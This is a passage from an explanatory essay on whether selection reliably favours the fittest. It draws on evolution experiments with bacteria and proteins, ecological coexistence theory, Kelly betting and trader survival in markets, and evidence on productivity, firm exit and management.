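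*E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, so this food went unused for many years. By 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations contained a mutant that could use a little of it. A duplication in the mutant's DNA had put a gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. By 33,000 generations, its descendants could use all the citrate, and the population grew several-fold. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 70,000 generations.

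Lenski's group tested whether a single rare mutation was enough to let the bacteria use citrate, in which case the ability could have appeared at any time in any of the populations. They revived frozen samples from the population that had evolved the ability and let them evolve again. No sample from before 20,000 generations produced bacteria that could use citrate. Some later samples did, though rarely, and more often if they came from close to the time of the original event. So the ability depended on earlier mutations as well as on chance.

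Leon and colleagues inserted the active citrate gene into earlier bacteria to find out what had held them back. In the original ancestor, the gene seemed to give an advantage of about 1%, near the limit of what they could measure. In the strain where the ability to use citrate evolved, the advantage was 2.4%. But the gene was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from the same population, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Bacteria had adapted to glucose in ways that made it harmful to start using citrate, and it took further mutations to make the gene beneficial again.

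Leon and colleagues conclude that competition kept citrate use from spreading at the beginning, even though the gene already helped the ancestor slightly. Early in the experiment, many other mutations gave much larger advantages. Bacteria with those mutations would have driven out weak citrate users before they could acquire the further mutations needed to use citrate well. Once the pace of improvement slowed, the weak users could survive long enough to acquire them.

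This is a serious problem for forecasts based on which type is fitter now. The weak citrate users had better long-term prospects than their rivals, because their descendants could gain a large new food supply. But selection favoured whichever bacteria were multiplying fastest at the time. Repeated mutation could not help the citrate users while better competitors kept appearing.

Adaptation was more repeatable after the bacteria had evolved the ability to use citrate. Blount and colleagues founded 24 new populations from citrate users and let them evolve for 2,500 generations, half of them with citrate as their only food. Many of the same genetic changes appeared independently in different populations. But all 24 came from closely related bacteria, so the experiment could not show what would have happened from very different starting points.

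### Rerunning the evolution of a protein

Xie and colleagues varied the starting point. They studied the BCL-2 family, a group of proteins that help control when animal cells destroy themselves. These proteins work partly by binding to other proteins, including BID and NOXA. An early ancestor of the family bound both, but one branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA.

The team started with two human proteins and four extinct ones, whose sequences they had inferred by comparing the proteins of living animals. They put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria, and engineered the bacteria so that the virus could spread well only if its protein bound the right partners. Three of the proteins had to lose the ability to bind NOXA while still binding BID, and the other three had to gain it. They ran the experiment four separate times for each protein, and each run lasted four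 days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

All 24 runs produced proteins with the required binding, but their mutations were very different. Of the 100 mutations that reached a frequency of more than 5% in any run, 73 did so in only one. Two runs from the same starting protein differed on average in 78% of the mutations they acquired, so chance played a large role. Runs that began with different proteins but had the same target differed in 92%, so the starting protein mattered too.

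Chance had so much influence because many combinations of mutations could have the same effect. When one of the human proteins evolved to stop binding NOXA, the same mutation became common in all four runs. It worked only with certain other mutations, which differed from run to run.

The starting point mattered because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the protein. The researchers took sets of mutations that had worked in one protein and inserted them into others that had been selected for the same task. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations failed to produce the required binding. The runs differed more when their starting proteins had diverged further during evolution. Among the most distantly related proteins, the starting point contributed about three times as much as chance to the variation in results.

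### Function is more predictable than the route

Someone who knew what selection favoured in Lenski's flasks and Xie's bacteria could have predicted which function would improve, but not the mutations responsible. Selection acts on what a variant does, so if many sets of mutations have the same effect, it does not favour one set over another. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* also found that history affected the genes of evolving viruses but not their observable traits.

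The high success rate in Xie's experiment is partly due to its design, because a virus whose protein bound the wrong partners could hardly spread at all. Selection in nature is rarely so simple and strict. Success is also more likely when selection improves an existing function than when it requires a new one. All twelve of Lenski's populations got better at using glucose, which they could already eat, but only one evolved the ability to use the more plentiful citrate.

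Details sometimes repeat, as they did among the new populations of citrate users. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports many repeated genetic changes in starving bacteria, alongside frequent contingency. When details do not repeat, chance is not always the reason. In *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) compared the activity of thousands of genes in the gills of ten fish lineages that had independently moved into springs full of toxic hydrogen sulphide. Gene activity had changed in more similar ways in lineages from springs with similar water and climate, but closely related lineages were no more alike than distant ones. A biologist who knew only that all the springs were toxic might have attributed the differences between lineages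 to chance.

Proteins with the same function can also differ in what they evolve next. Xie and colleagues selected for proteins that bound NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. Human MCL-1, which binds both partners, evolved the new function readily. The researchers also started from two laboratory-evolved versions of human BCL-2 that bound both partners, but the viruses carrying them died out.

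## Whether there is a single fittest strategy

In the odds formula, one type has a fixed advantage, so it keeps spreading until its rivals are gone, unless chance events stop it. But an advantage can shrink as a type becomes common, or change with the weather or market prices. Competition may then have no winner, or the winner may be a type that did not look like the fittest.

### Why so many species share the same water

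In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, together in bottles, and the same one always won. According to the University of Michigan's *Competition and Resource Scarcity*, similar experiments with fruit flies, yeast and plants have generally ended with one species eliminated, as Park's did with flour beetles. Under what ecologists call the competitive exclusion principle, two species with the same needs cannot live in the same place indefinitely.

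In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why many species of phytoplankton coexist in lakes and oceans when the competitive exclusion principle predicts that the best competitor will displace the rest. Phytoplankton are microscopic algae that drift in sunlit water, and most need the same things, including light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus. The water is well stirred, and nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition should be severe. Yet a small volume of water may contain dozens of species.

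The principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so if many species coexist, at least one assumption must be false. Hutchinson called the principle "in a certain sense tautological" and, rather than reject it, used it to look for the false assumption. The ecologist LaMont Cole was more critical, warning in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

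Hutchinson most doubted the assumption that conditions stay the same long enough for one species to displace another. An alga that divides once a day and has a 10% advantage needs about 145 days to go from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000. By then the season has changed, and a different species may have the advantage. Plankton fall between bacteria, which can displace one another before conditions change much, and birds and mammals, which compete so slowly that each species has to cope with the whole range of seasons.

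Hutchinson saw a difficulty with this explanation. If the advantage keeps passing from one species to another, some species should eventually have a run of bad seasons and die out. But fossils in the mud of Linsley Pond, Connecticut, showed that the same few kinds of algae had been common there together for very long periods.

### The advantage of being rare

Species can coexist in the long run if each recovers whenever it becomes rare. Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, distinguishes mechanisms that make species more equal in average fitness from mechanisms that make each species limit its own growth more than its rivals' growth. Greater equality alone only slows exclusion, so lasting coexistence needs the second kind, which gives a species an advantage when it is rare.

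Ecologists can test whether two species can coexist by adding a few individuals of each to an established population of the other, as *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* explains. If both species increase when rare, neither can eliminate the other. In the flour beetle simulations, both declined when rare, so one always died out.

Changing weather can produce a rare-type advantage if a species keeps some of what it gains in good years. Chesson calls this the storage effect. Suppose tree species A and B compete for space in a forest. Each year 10% of the trees die, and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to how many seeds each species makes. Wet and dry years alternate. In a wet year an A tree makes 15 times as many seeds as a B tree, and in a dry year a B tree makes 5 times as many as an A tree.

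When B is rare, its numbers multiply by 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in a dry year and by 0.9 + 0.1/15 = 0.907 in a wet one, a gain of 27% over the two years. By the same calculation, A gains 121% when it is rare. Both species therefore persist, although A is better on average. If the trees lived for only one year, B would multiply by 5 in a dry year and by 1/15 in a wet one, losing two thirds of its numbers every two years. Varying weather lets B persist only because its adult trees live through the wet years. The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* notes that dormant seeds can carry short-lived plants through bad years in the same way.

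A field experiment found that rare-type advantages can be strong. In *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (2009), ecologists studied annual plants on serpentine soil and calculated how fast each species would grow without that advantage. The predicted growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude, enough for some species to quickly exclude others. After two generations in the field, communities that kept the advantage were more than 50% more diverse, by a standard index, than communities that followed the prediction. Species also grew faster when the researchers made them rarer.

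Not every strain has a fixed fitness, even in Lenski's flasks, which are constantly shaken and contain one main food. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues, 2025) reports competitions between pairs of strains made with one or two of five beneficial mutations from the early generations of his experiment. One strain in each pair started at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread.

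Part of the reason is that a strain that grows 10% faster also uses up the glucose about 9% sooner when it dominates the flask, which leaves less time each day for its advantage to build up. This can slow a takeover but cannot stop one, because the faster strain still grows faster until the food runs out. In two of the pairs, however, the advantage changed sign, so each strain would gain when rare and the two could coexist. Ascensao and colleagues attribute this to some other interaction that they have not identified. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports a similar case in one of Lenski's own populations, where two types of bacteria lived side by side for more than 14,000 generations and no third type replaced them both.

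Behrenfeld, O’Malley and colleagues (2021) offer a rival explanation for the plankton in *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox*. They point out that the cells are usually too far apart to take nutrients from one another directly, and they ask why there are only tens of thousands of phytoplankton species, compared with hundreds of thousands of land plant species. In their model, small animals eat algae about as fast as the algae divide, so slower-growing species gradually disappear. The many remaining species are almost equally fit, so none is the single fittest, and their populations are so large that drift takes an extremely long time to eliminate any of them.

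### Bacteria that play rock-paper-scissors

Types can also beat one another in a circle. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues put together three strains of *E. coli*. One makes a toxin, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant. The toxin makers kill the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because the mutations that keep the toxin out also make it harder to take in food. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin makers, which use resources to make the toxin and lose some of their cells when those cells burst to release it. According to the review *Spatial structure*, all three kinds coexist in natural populations.

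The researchers grew the three bacterial strains together in three ways. In the first, they copied the pattern of patches onto a fresh plate each day by pressing the old plate onto velvet and then pressing the fresh plate onto the same velvet. In the second, they pressed the old plate down several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. In the third, they grew the strains in shaken flasks.

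On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained common for the whole week, or about 66 generations. Patches of toxin makers advanced into sensitive patches, resistant patches into toxin makers, and sensitive patches into resistant ones. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the toxin reached sensitive cells everywhere. Once the sensitive cells were nearly gone, the resistant strain displaced the toxin makers and was the only one still detectable.

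Ranking the strains by growth rate would not have predicted this winner, because the sensitive strain grew faster than the resistant one. The resistant strain won because the toxin makers had removed the sensitive strain, the only competitor that could beat it. The scrambled plates are the best evidence that mixing made the difference, since they had the same food and surface as the undisturbed ones. The team stopped after a week because sensitive cells had begun to produce new resistant mutants, so the experiment does not show that the three strains would have coexisted indefinitely.

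*Biodiversity in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games*, by Weidl, Cremer and Frey, describes later theoretical work in which the outcome depends on how far the bacteria move. Local interaction kept any one strain of these bacteria from taking over, whereas in Ellison's ring of players it allowed one convention to take over quickly.

### Growth that compounds

In the cases so far, a type's advantage has depended on its rivals. Another problem is that when a type's growth varies from one period to the next, its average growth can be a poor guide to its long-run success.

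Suppose a volatile type doubles in good periods and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad ones, and good and bad periods are equally likely. Its average growth factor is (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2. A steady type multiplies by 1.05 every period. The steady type does better in the long run despite its lower average, because one good and one bad period together multiply the volatile type by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the steady type by 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10. After 50 good and 50 bad periods, a million volatile individuals have shrunk to about 14, and a million steady ones have grown to 131 million.

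Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which for two equally likely factors is the square root of their product. For the volatile type it is √0.8, or about 0.89. Its expected growth factor per period is still 1.2, so after 100 periods its expected population is 83 million times its starting size. But almost all of that expected value comes from rare runs with far more good periods than usual. The volatile type is ahead of the steady one only if at least 60 of the 100 periods are good, which has a probability of 2.8%.

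This reasoning requires all members of the volatile type to have their good and bad periods together, as plants do in a drought. If each individual's luck is independent, about half of a large population does well in every period, so the population grows by a factor of about 1.2 each time and beats the steady type. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, trace the use of the geometric mean to work by Lewontin and Cohen, and by Gillespie, on selection in environments that fluctuate for everyone at once.

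A type can raise its long-run growth rate by spreading its risk. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* revisits an example in which parents divide their offspring between two habitats. In the first, the population multiplies by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third. In the second, it shrinks by 2% every year. A population that lives only in the first habitat grows by 0.27% a year in the long run. If it sends a fifth of its offspring to the second, it grows by 0.34%, even though the second habitat could not sustain a population by itself. But the paper's main point is that the strategy with the highest geometric-mean fitness is not always the most likely to survive. A small population can die out in a run of bad years, long before differences in long-run growth have much effect.

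### The Kelly rule

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, applied the same mathematics to gambling in 1956. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads that pays even money. Someone who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth, but has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left after ten tosses. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his wealth, its average logarithmic growth per toss is:

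g = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The bettor's long-run growth rate is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of his wealth he stakes on each toss. This gives f = 0.2, and his wealth then grows by about 2% per toss in the long run. If he stakes half of it each time, it shrinks by about 3% per toss, even though every bet is in his favour.

At even odds, staking 20% of his money on heads has the same result as putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails, because either way he ends up with 120% of his money after heads and 80% after tails. So the Kelly rule is to divide the money among the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

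In a financial market, the odds are prices, which depend on what the other traders do. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that the market still selects for the rule under which a trader's share of total wealth is expected to grow fastest. If only one trader uses that rule, he eventually owns everything. A trader follows this rule if he saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else and divides his investments according to the true probabilities.

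Being rational does not guarantee survival in this model. A trader who knows the true probabilities but dislikes risk may sensibly bet less than under the Kelly rule. Another trader with mistaken beliefs may happen to invest closer to it. If both save at the same rate, the second can drive the first out of the market.

### Why accurate traders survive

Blume and Easley (2006) work through a simple market of this kind in *The Market Organism*. In a version with numbers, it rains on 60% of days. Anna believes this, while Ben thinks it rains on 50%. Each starts with $50 and divides it between rain and no rain according to those beliefs. They then split the $100 pot in proportion to how much each bet on the outcome that occurred.

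Anna puts $30 on rain and Ben puts $25, so a claim that pays $1 if it rains has a market price of 55 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. The ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's changes by a factor of 30/25 = 1.2 if it rains and 20/25 = 0.8 if it stays dry. These are the same figures as the gambler's, and in the long run the ratio grows by 2% a day. After about 228 days, Anna typically has 99% of the wealth, and the price of the claim is close to 60 cents.

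The wealth shares change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. But the market in this example cannot become more accurate than its best trader. If Anna believed it rains on 58% of days, the price would settle at 58 cents.

In this example Anna and Ben save at the same rate. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*) let traders choose how much to save as well as how to invest. They assumed complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. Attitudes to risk then have no effect on who survives. If traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only traders whose beliefs are correct, or become so, survive.

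This happens because traders give up income in futures they consider impossible in exchange for income in futures they expect. Ben is certain that over many years it will rain on about half of all days, so he willingly sells his claims to income in any future where it rains on 60% of them. It does rain on 60% of days, and he has already sold his income in that future.

Patience can make up for error, because a more patient trader saves more. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index, and a trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything:

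survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

When the true probability of rain is p and the trader believes it is q, the error is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Anna's error is zero and Ben's is 0.020. If Anna's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ben's index is higher, so he ends up with all the wealth, and the price of rain settles at 50 cents, which is wrong.

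Copying whoever is richest can be ruinous, although Alchian thought imitation would help good practices spread. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) gives an example in which two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other, while a third always copies the current leader. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the first two traders put the chance of rain at 60% and 40%. The copier can switch only after the lead has changed. On the day it changes, the copier has 40% of his money on the actual outcome and the new leader has 60%, so the copier loses a third of his wealth relative to the new leader. After ten changes, he has less than 2% of what he would have had by keeping pace with the leader, even with no trading fees.

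### When traders cannot bet on everything

Nobody can buy insurance against every event, so real markets are incomplete. A trader does not lose money to better-informed people by being wrong about something nobody can bet on. For example, suppose the only available claim pays out on any day with rain or snow, and a trader greatly overestimates the chance of snow and underestimates the chance of rain. If he is right about the chance of getting either one, and his other income does not depend on the weather, he invests exactly as an accurate trader would.

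In other cases, errors affect prices and accurate traders still disappear. Blume and Easley give an example in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Accurate traders see that it is a poor investment, so they save less and spend more. That is the best choice given their preferences, but it shrinks their share of the wealth towards nothing.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that such failures occur in a broad class of incomplete markets, where the beliefs with which a trader can survive always include some false ones. They also construct economies in which a trader survives, and his errors change prices, even though he is both less patient and less accurate than his rival and would have lost everything in complete markets.

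These theorems are about model economies and do not measure how often real investors with false beliefs prosper. The result for complete markets also assumes that total income stays within fixed bounds, and Massari notes that in a growing economy, attitudes to risk can affect who survives.

### Efficient firms that fail

The same difficulty arises for firms when their behaviour changes prices. In Nelson and Winter's model, where prices were fixed, the most profitable policy stayed the most profitable as it spread. In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that anyone who uses selection to justify assuming profit maximisation should model the selection process itself. Blume and Easley's 2002 model does this with prices that respond to what firms do. In it, only profit maximisers remain if the economy settles down, but it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient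 ones in the meantime.

This can happen because prices depend on which firms have the capital. Suppose some brickworks burn gas and can make a pallet of bricks for $90, while others burn waste wood and need $100. A pallet sells for $105. The gas-fired firms earn more and expand until their own demand for gas has raised their cost to $110. They now lose money on every pallet, while the wood-burning firms still make a profit. If the gas-fired firms run out of cash before the price of gas falls, the wood-burning firms take the whole market, and no gas-fired firm is left to benefit when gas becomes cheap again.

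Even without such price changes, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends may not last the longest, as in Dutta and Radner's model. Suppose a firm starts with a reserve of $5 million, gains $1 million in 60% of years and loses $1 million in the other 40%. Its owners take out anything above $5 million, and it goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. On average, it goes bankrupt after about 74 years.

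If an identical firm pays no dividends, its reserve tends to grow, and the probability that it ever goes bankrupt is only (0.4/0.6)<sup>5</sup>, or 13%. But its owners never receive anything. After several centuries, most surviving firms would be ones that had hoarded cash, and an economist would be wrong to infer from their survival that they had maximised the value of dividends.

### Evolutionary suicide

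The cases above all leave survivors, but selection can also favour a trait that drives the whole population to extinction. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. The selfish mouse genes that Lewontin described can cause it, and it can also happen when individuals stop contributing to something everyone needs.

Suppose some animals in a population keep watch for predators, and that guarding reduces an animal's offspring by 10%. Everyone benefits from the guards. If g is the share of the population that guards, the growth factors are:

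- Non-guards: 0.8 + 0.5g
- Guards: 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.5g)

When everyone guards, the population can grow by 17% a generation. Non-guards multiply about 11% faster than guards, whatever the value of g. By the odds formula, non-guards go from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000 in about 131 generations. The population starts to shrink once guards fall to about half of it. When the guards are gone, it shrinks by 20% a generation, and a million animals dwindle to one in about 62 generations.

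In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported an experiment on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that gathers into clumps when it starves. Some of the bacteria in a clump turn into tough spores, while many others die. The researchers mixed normal bacteria with cheats, which form few spores by themselves but more than their share in mixed clumps, and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some mixtures died out after the cheats had spread. In others, either the cheats died out and the normal bacteria recovered, or both survived.

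The different outcomes show that a harmful trait can spread at first without destroying its population. In the guard example, extinction is certain because non-guards keep their advantage however rare guards become. If guards did better than non-guards once they were rare enough, some would remain, and the population would survive if enough remained to keep it from shrinking.

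## How fast markets remove weaker firms

Competition is usually expected to remove inefficient firms, though in theory a market can favour them. If competition removes them quickly, factories that make the same product should be about equally efficient, because the wasteful ones will have closed. Efficient firms should also grow faster than their rivals and close less often. Economists can check these predictions because statistical offices have followed thousands of individual factories for decades.

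### How much factories differ

A factory's productivity is its output relative to the labour, machinery and materials it uses. In the average narrowly defined American industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile (Syverson, *What Determines Productivity?*, 2010). One of these narrow industries is saw blade manufacturing (Syverson, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, 2012).

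The gap is wider in China and India than in the United States. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, Hsieh and Klenow (2008) found that the 90th-percentile plant earned 5.0 times as much revenue from the same inputs as the 10th-percentile plant in India, 4.9 times as much in China and 3.3 times as much in the United States. Their method gives larger ratios than Syverson's.

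In Hsieh and Klenow's model, an efficient plant keeps expanding and cutting its price until an extra dollar of inputs earns no more there than anywhere else. If large gaps in these earnings persist, something is holding back the good plants or supporting the bad ones. Suppose two firms are equally good, but one borrows from a state bank at 5% and the other from a moneylender at 20%. The first buys machines until another $100 worth would earn $5 a year, while the second stops at $20. Moving $100 of machines from the first firm to the second would add $15 a year to the country's output.

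Hsieh and Klenow calculated that narrowing the gaps in what plants earn from the same inputs to the American level would raise manufacturing productivity by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India. China's state-owned plants earned 41% less from the same inputs than private ones did, which suggests that subsidies were keeping them open. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020) warn in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* that some of the gaps may be errors in the data. A plant with no nearby rivals can also look efficient when it is not, because it can charge high prices.

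Syverson reports that a plant with a lead over its rivals typically keeps 60% to 80% of that lead a year later. He takes this as evidence that differences last, but a plant cannot take over a market with a lead that shrinks this fast. Suppose a lead makes a plant grow 3% faster than its rivals this year, and this effect shrinks by 30% a year. The plant's total gain in relative size is about 3% × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …), or 10%, however long it operates. The odds formula predicts a takeover because it assumes a constant advantage. Some plants may have a permanent lead as well as a temporary one, and these could gain much more.

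### Dividing up a gain in productivity

The spread between plants does not show how much selection contributes to progress. To measure that, economists divide an industry's productivity gain into parts. In this made-up industry, average productivity, weighted by market share, rises from 100 to 114:

| Plant | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
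| A | 50% | 110 | 60% | 120 |
| B | 30% | 100 | 20% | 105 |
| C | 20% | 75 | closed | – |
| D | not yet open | – | 20% | 105 |

The main method of Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, divides the 14 points as follows:

- Improvement within plants, at their old market shares: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5
- Shifts in market share, at the plants' old productivity: 0.1 × (110 − 100) − 0.1 × (100 − 100) = 1.0
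- A cross term for plants whose productivity and share both changed: 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5
- Entry: 0.2 × (105 − 100) = 1.0
- Exit: 0.2 × (100 − 75) = 5.0

These parts match the terms of Price's equation. Exit and shifts in market share make up the selection term, which contributes 6 points. Exit belongs there because a plant that closes is like a parent with no offspring. Improvement within plants and the cross term make up the transmission term, which contributes 7. The remaining point comes from plant D, which has no parent in this example.

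Foster and colleagues applied the method to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, when productivity rose by about 10%. Improvement within plants accounted for 48% of the gain, the cross term for 34%, and entry and exit together for 26%. Shifts in market share among the surviving plants contributed −8%, because customers moved slightly towards plants that had been less productive in 1977. New plants were more productive than the 1977 average, so entry supplied some of the 26%, and selection in Price's sense (market-share shifts plus exit) accounted for less than 18% of the gain.

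That figure leaves out some of what competition does. Many new plants fail within a few years, and a comparison of 1977 with 1987 misses a plant that opened in 1979 and closed in 1984. The new plants that do appear have already survived some selection. If a plant improved in 1979 and won customers in 1983 as a result, its growth is counted in the cross term, even though that growth is also an effect of competition.

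Random errors in recorded output also inflate the cross term. A second method, which is less sensitive to these errors, attributes 65% of the gain to improvement within plants, 10% to shifts in market share, and 25% to entry and exit. By this method, improvement within plants accounted for about 80% of the gain in upswings but only about half in downturns, so selection seems to matter more then. These results come from factories and may not apply elsewhere. In the service industries that *Aggregate Productivity Growth* covers, growth came mainly from better new establishments replacing old ones.

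Competition can also make firms improve without removing them. In the American steel industry, mini-mills were taking business from large traditional mills, and the average steelworker's mill had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987, and 93% of the gain came from improvement within mills. If the owners of the old mills cut waste to avoid closing, competition caused much of this improvement, even though improvement within mills does not count as selection.

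### Do better firms grow faster?

In Nelson and Winter's model, firms use their profits to expand, so more productive firms grow faster. Among real firms, higher productivity often doesn't lead to faster growth. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) studied large samples of Italian and French manufacturers and found that more productive firms had persistently higher profits but hardly grew any faster. Productivity explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth.

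In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues thought this method might underestimate the effect of lasting differences between firms. They used one that accounts for those differences, with data on about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the variation in yearly sales growth, depending on the country.

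Almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms grew when they became more productive relative to their rivals, but firms that were already more productive grew little faster than the rest. Growth may itself have caused some of the productivity gains, since a sudden rise in orders can raise output per worker.

The link was also weak over longer periods. When Dosi and colleagues averaged each firm's results over several years, productivity explained about 10% of the variation in growth in France and the United Kingdom, and about 15% in Germany and the United States. If growth rates followed a bell curve, a forecast this accurate would be right about which of two firms grew faster 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

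Dosi and colleagues could not reliably tell when a firm had closed, so their results do not cover exit, where the evidence for selection is much better. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied. According to Foster and colleagues, this remains true after researchers account for a plant's size and age.

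Even when weak plants close more often than strong ones, an industry can take a long time to change. Suppose that 10% of weak plants and 5% of strong plants close each year, and that new plants copy randomly chosen survivors. If half of the plants are strong at first, the share of strong plants rises to 63% after ten years and reaches 99% after 85 years. If some of the copies are flawed, the share may never reach 99%.

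### Why weaker firms survive

In Syverson's model, growth becomes less profitable as a firm gets larger, because its costs rise or it has to cut its price to find more buyers. Even the most productive firm therefore stops expanding before it takes the whole market. Firms below a certain level of productivity close because they cannot cover their costs. The rest can coexist indefinitely, even though some are much more productive than others.

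That minimum level depends partly on sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by closing. Suppose a new cement works would cost $50 a tonne to run, plus $20 a tonne to repay its construction. Nobody builds one until the price reaches $70, so an old works that costs $65 a tonne to run can stay open at a price of $68. If construction added only $5 a tonne, new firms would push the price down to $55 and the old works would close. In the first case, keeping the old works open is not necessarily wasteful, because replacing it would cost $70 a tonne and running it costs $65. Some of the spread in productivity would therefore remain even in a well-functioning market.

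Distance also protects firms from competition. Ready-mixed concrete starts to set soon after mixing, so a plant competes only with others nearby. In a 2004 study of this industry, Syverson found that productivity was higher on average and varied less in places with denser demand, where customers could more easily switch to another supplier.

Firms in the same industry may also compete for different customers. Dosi and colleagues note that the Fiat 500 does not compete with the Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. They suggest that productivity may matter a great deal within each of these smaller markets, even if it does not predict growth across the whole industry. This could explain why changes in productivity predicted growth better than levels did. A cheaper way of making small cars helps Fiat against other small-car makers, whether or not its workers produce as much revenue as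 Ferrari's. Testing this would require data on individual products.

### Credit for failing firms

A firm that loses money can survive as long as somebody lends to it. After Japanese share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many banks kept lending to companies that could not repay them, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. Economists call such companies zombie firms. In 2008 Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap identified them by looking for companies that paid so little interest that they must have received subsidised credit. Healthy firms invested less and created fewer jobs in industries where zombies became more common. The zombies had kept workers and customers who might otherwise have gone to better firms.

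Japan also has a negative exit effect, meaning that firm closures lower average productivity. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, cite earlier research that found the same effect in the late 1980s, so zombie lending after the crash cannot be the whole explanation. Even during Japan's rapid growth in the 1960s and early 1970s, most of the productivity gains at listed companies came from improvement within firms.

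Gerth, Briggs and Diaz (2025), in *Exit and entry dynamics of UK firms*, found that after the 2008 financial crisis, productive British firms closed while unproductive ones entered and survived. Firms with more debt also lasted longer. They blame banks for supporting weak borrowers while better firms could not get credit. These findings are the opposite of what Foster and colleagues' figures for American downturns would suggest, so a recession does not reliably remove the weakest firms.

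Lack of credit can keep a productive firm small even if it survives. In *Rank Reversal*, Fattal Jaef studies countries where less productive firms are larger than more productive ones, and finds financial problems a more promising explanation than state ownership.

### Good management that does not spread

Alchian expected managers to copy successful firms. If they did so quickly, weak firms could catch up rather than close. To find out how much management matters, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen arranged telephone interviews with managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The interviewers scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it set targets and promoted employees, without telling the managers.

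Syverson recounts that firms with higher management scores were more productive and more likely to survive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity. This was only a tenth to a quarter of the gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity.

Firms facing more competition tended to be better managed. Family firms also tended to be better managed, but those where the founder's eldest son had inherited the job of chief executive tended to be worse managed. An heir chosen by birth order does not have to outperform other candidates, and a family that owns the firm can keep him in the job as long as the firm can pay its bills. This form of succession was more common in Britain and France, which also had more very badly managed firms.

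The interviews could not show whether good management caused the success. In a 2013 paper, Bloom and several colleagues tested this with an experiment on 17 textile firms near Mumbai. They gave randomly chosen plants free help from a consulting firm, which spent one month assessing each plant and four months introducing practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and tracking stock. The comparison plants received only the assessment. In the first year, productivity at the plants with full help rose by 17% relative to the others.

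Many owners had not heard of these practices, and others did not think the practices would be profitable. They faced little competitive pressure to find out. Tariffs restricted imports. Owners were also reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives could manage one. A well-run firm whose owner had few sons or brothers could not easily expand and take its rivals' customers.

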